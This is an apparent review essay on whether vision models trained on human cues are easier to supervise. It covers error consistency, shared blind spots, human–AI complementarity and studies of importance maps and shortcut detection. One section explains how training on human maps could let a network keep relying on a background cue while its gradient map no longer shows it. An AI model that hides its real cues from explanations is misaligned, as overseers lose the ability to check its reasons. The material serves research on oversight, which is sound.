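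Buckner proposes three ways to investigate a pattern. Researchers can look for its cause, as they did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a step in the network's calculations. They can check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They can also change the pattern and see what else changes. If a pattern in a protein helps scientists control how the protein folds, it is unlikely to be an artefact. If a migraine makes someone see a pattern in a forest, treating the migraine has no effect on the forest.

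Networks of several designs, trained at different hospitals, all detected race from X-rays, yet some of the signal came from how staff took the images. Agreement between networks is therefore not enough to show that a cue comes from the patient's body, and researchers also need to vary the recording equipment and settings. The retinal cues have better support because most are blood vessel measurements that were also confirmed in new photographs.

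Buckner discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that some properties seem natural to people because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. That is a reason to trust human cues for recognizing animals or fruit, but not for reading X-rays, which played no part in human evolution. However, Makino and colleagues point out that there is usually a physiological reason why doctors' cues indicate disease. A pattern that a network discovers can gain the same support if researchers find out what causes it.

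The ability to detect hidden patterns can therefore help or harm patients, depending on what the patterns reflect. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays, which gave researchers a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. But a diagnostic model that relies on patterns reflecting race has a hidden bias. Models can also learn shortcuts, and *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that some models for detecting COVID-19 had learned to recognize which hospital an image came from.

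Models can also learn shortcuts that any doctor could see. Makino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma. Its false-alarm rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

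## Whether shared cues help people supervise a model

Any doctor could see the skin markings that misled the melanoma classifier without knowing that the classifier relied on them. Someone who supervises a model has to predict when it will err, notice when it has erred, and check whether its answers have a sound basis. Sharing cues might make one of these tasks easier and another harder. Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment that trained a vision model on human cues and then measured how well people supervised it, so the evidence for each task is indirect.

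### Predicting errors

If a person and a model rely on the same cues, the same pictures should be difficult for both. The person could then predict the model's errors from the pictures they would struggle with themselves. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to test this. Error consistency, which Athreya and Malladi also use, measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if two observers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

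In the earlier example, a person and a model each name 80% of pictures correctly and agree on 84%, which gives an error consistency of 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. The model misnames 12 of the 20 pictures that the person gets wrong (60%), but only 8 of the 80 that the person gets right (10%).

For any two observers with the same error rate e, the first of those percentages is:

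model's error rate on pictures the person gets wrong = e + (1 − e) × error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen networks on silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict pictures. On the line drawings and cue-conflict pictures, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero, so a person's mistakes would have been almost no help in predicting a network's. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. A supervisor who had studied one network's errors might therefore have predicted another's better than someone who went by their own mistakes.

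Newer models make errors more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of models trained on very large collections of web pictures, reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 on distorted images. If the person and the model each got 20% of the pictures wrong, the model would fail on 32% to 56% of the pictures the person got wrong.

A model can have low error consistency with people even when it uses the same cues. If a person is right on 90% of pictures and a model on 60%, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.29, even if the model fails on every picture the person gets wrong. Qian and colleagues found that such differences in accuracy partly explain the low values for people and networks. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. Yet a supervisor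 can easily predict a nearly perfect model by expecting it to be right every time.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, published in March 2026, compares people and models at matched levels of difficulty. The researchers used pictures with 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast, and measured how far each level reduced human accuracy relative to its normal variation on clear pictures. This let them compare mild blur with mild noise, for example. They excluded pictures so distorted that people could only guess, and tested 31 models on the rest.

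Models that combine vision and language made the most consistently human-like errors. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, transformers erred more like people, and convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell to almost zero for blur and noise. A supervisor who learned to predict a convolutional network's errors on slightly blurred pictures could therefore be badly wrong about very blurred ones.

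Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. One person's error on a picture predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. The researchers argue that a model with human-like errors would be "more predictable and interpretable", but they did not ask anyone to predict a model's answers.

People also differ from each other, so a model that resembles people on average may not help a particular supervisor. In Athreya and Malladi's tests of visual grouping, error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Greater accuracy can also come with less human-like errors. In the same tests, SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its successes correlated at only 0.53 with the share of people who got each item right, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from early 2026.

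### Noticing errors

Shared difficulties help people predict a model's errors, but they also create shared blind spots. Suppose a person and a model each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors coincide completely, both err on 10%. The next table gives the results for 1,000 cases:

| Error consistency | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong |
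|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a supervisor's errors are independent of the model's, a supervisor who judges each case before seeing the model's answer could catch 90 of the model's 100 errors. With an error consistency of 0.5, the supervisor could catch 45, and with complete overlap, none. Higher error consistency therefore makes a model's errors easier to predict but harder to notice.

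The drawback of independence is that the supervisor also disagrees with the model in the 90 cases where only the supervisor is wrong. Someone therefore has to settle 180 disagreements to correct 90 of the model's errors. If the supervisor overruled the model each time, the final answers would be no more accurate than the supervisor's own.

A supervisor who mislabels the same picture as a model can still notice a problem if their labels differ. If the model calls a blurred cat a dog and the supervisor calls it a bear, the disagreement shows that something is wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* therefore also measures how often two observers give the same wrong label. When contrast was very low, people and models often failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong labels. Under mild distortion, however, several models agreed with people on wrong labels almost as often as people agreed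 with each other, and a supervisor would probably miss those errors. When there are only two possible answers, as in deciding whether a scan shows cancer, two observers who are both wrong always agree.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied when combining human and machine judgements helps. Complementarity means that a person and a machine do better together than either could without the other. They collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks classified the same pictures. A statistical program then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

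The program estimated the correlation between the labels that the two members of each pair tended to favour. It was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. The mixed pairs therefore brought more independent information to each picture.

The mathematics shows how much this matters. Let a classifier's ability be how clearly its score for the right label stands out from its scores for the wrong ones. If two equally able classifiers have correlation ρ, combining them multiplies that ability by:

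√(2 / (1 + ρ))

If the correlation between two classifiers is 0.7, adding the second raises ability by about 8%. The gain is 20% at a correlation of 0.4, and there is no gain at 1. Training a model to judge pictures as people do could raise its correlation with them and so reduce what it adds to a person's judgement.

A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes did worse than two people. A mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Within that range, a network could be less accurate than a person and still help more than a second person would. When one member of a pair is much more accurate than the other, a higher correlation between them can even improve the combined answer.

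Confidence helped settle disagreements. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the program used only their labels, and 74.8% when it also used both sides' confidence and allowed for the categories each tended to confuse.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment", and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human vision. Their result applies to a program that combines people's answers with the networks', since the participants never saw the networks' choices. The experiment measures how much information independent errors provide, but a real supervisor might use less of it, by deferring to the model too readily or ignoring it when it is right.

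A model that relies on patterns people cannot see may offer more of this independence, but its errors are also harder to predict. People can partly resolve this conflict by learning which cues the model uses, even if they don't use those cues themselves, and explanations are supposed to help them learn this.

### Checking a model's reasons

An explanation can look right to people without being true of the model. An importance map that highlights a cup's handle looks right because people would use the handle to recognize the cup, but it is true of the model only if the model's answer depends on the handle. Asking people whether they like a map tests only whether it looks right.

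A better test is whether maps help people predict a model's answers to new pictures, which Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to seven others. Some participants also saw an importance map with each of the first five pictures, but nobody saw maps during the predictions, in case a map gave away the answer. The study had 1,150 participants and compared six kinds of map.

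There were three tasks. In the first, a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. In the third, a network often confused two species of fox, and the researchers chose pictures so that half of its answers were wrong. The next table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds:

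| Task | No map | Most helpful kind of map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% |

Maps helped participants most when the network relied on a cue that people would not use to identify the animal. Once participants saw that the background mattered, they could predict the network's answers, including its errors. This is good evidence that people can predict a model without sharing its cues.

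None of the maps helped people in the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map can show that a cue is at the ears, for example, but not what the cue is. The highlighted parts did look more alike in the fox task than in the other two, but three tasks are too few to establish this explanation. If it is right, a model that relies on the same parts of an image as people could still be hard to predict.

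Standard computer tests of whether a map accurately describes a model did not identify the most helpful maps either. These tests usually erase the parts a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's score falls. Some of the maps that did best on them were among the least useful to people. A map therefore has to be both accurate and understandable to be useful.

People can predict a model more easily when its shortcut is as obvious as snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could discover a shortcut they did not know about. The researchers trained models to rely on a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.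 Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a shortcut.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none. The first was an importance map. The second was a concept test, which measures how much the model's answer depends on a property that someone has named in advance, such as stripes. The third was a list of the training pictures that had most influenced the answer. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut, where 1 means "definitely not" and 5 means "definitely":

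| Explanation | Not told of possible shortcuts | Told of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Importance map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and had the concept test rejected the faulty model. Importance maps made participants who were unaware of any shortcut slightly more wary of the faulty model, which they gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for a sound model. But that rating would not keep a faulty model out of use.

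Importance maps also gave false positives. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to a picture, the maps often highlighted it even for a model that did not rely on it. Neither the maps nor the concept test reliably revealed a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Training a model to use human-like cues could help, because a supervisor would not have to detect a shortcut that the model does not use. But the training would have to stop the model from relying on the shortcut, not just keep the shortcut from showing up in explanations.

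*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. A good score shows that an explanation contains a sign of the shortcut, but people still have to recognize that sign.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study is small and does not involve pictures, but it suggests that researchers who test whether human-like cues help supervisors should measure how accurately supervisors predict the model's behavior as well as how much they trust it.

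### When training targets the explanation

*Sparks of Explainability*, Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, cites the limited usefulness of importance maps as one reason to train models on human explanations. If a model reasons more like a person, its maps might be easier to understand. The thesis abstract mentions no test of whether people could predict such models better.

Training on maps could also make the maps less informative. Before such training, a supervisor who sees a bright patch on the kitchen tap can tell that the model may be using the background to recognize a cup. Fel and colleagues' map-matching loss penalizes that patch. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network rely less on the tap, or by changing how the network uses the tap so that the map no longer shows it.

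Suppose a network adds 5 points to its score for "cup" whenever the brightness of the tap is above 0.5. If the tap's brightness is 1, darkening it slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero and the gradient map is dark at the tap. But painting out the tap would remove all 5 points. Real networks usually respond less abruptly, but the example shows that a gradient map can match people's perfectly while the model still relies on the background.

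Nobody appears to have shown that vision models trained on human maps hide their cues in this way. In Fel and colleagues' experiment with partly hidden pictures, the trained network made better use of the parts that people consider important, which suggests that training changed more than the map. But the experiment did not show that the network had stopped using the other parts. A developer could check whether it had by painting out the background of complete pictures and measuring how far the score falls. This check remains informative as long as the network is not also trained to pass it.

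### The closest experiment

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, trained models on human judgements and then measured how well people performed with the models' help. For each judgement, a person saw a reference picture and chose which of two others looked more like it. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 both to match these choices and to classify the pictures. One task was to tell butterflies from moths, and the other was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays.

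The model then helped new participants by finding examples. For each test picture, it selected the most similar training picture from each of the two categories, and the participant chose a category after looking at both. Participants did not see the model's own answer. The next table shows how often they were right:

| Source of the examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
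| Model trained on labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Model trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice within each category | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The human judgements made the examples much more useful. The large difference for butterflies was partly due to the ordinary model's examples, which were worse than random ones, apparently because they confused people. Even compared with random examples, the improvement was 17.8 points for butterflies and 13.2 for X-rays. None of the participants needed medical training.

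This result concerns people's own accuracy, not their ability to supervise a model. Ordinary classifiers were right about 97% of the time on both tasks, so participants would have done better by accepting a classifier's answers than by using the examples. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies report a benefit from AI advice mainly because the AI was already more accurate than people. The harder test is whether people with help are more accurate than both unaided people and the AI.

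Liu and colleagues also tried a more persuasive choice of examples, pairing the most similar picture from the category the model predicted with the least similar picture from the other category. Accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and 90.0% for X-rays. But this method makes the model's answer look right whether or not it is, and the researchers warn that it could lead people to rely on the model too much. A model that can predict which pictures people find similar can therefore help them judge a case themselves, but it can also make its own errors more convincing.

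A direct test of supervision would compare two equally accurate models, one trained on human cues and the other on the same cues paired with the wrong pictures. Participants would predict each model's answers to new pictures, judge which of its answers were wrong, and look for a shortcut the researchers had planted. The models must be equally accurate because a model that errs less often is easier to predict, whichever cues it uses.
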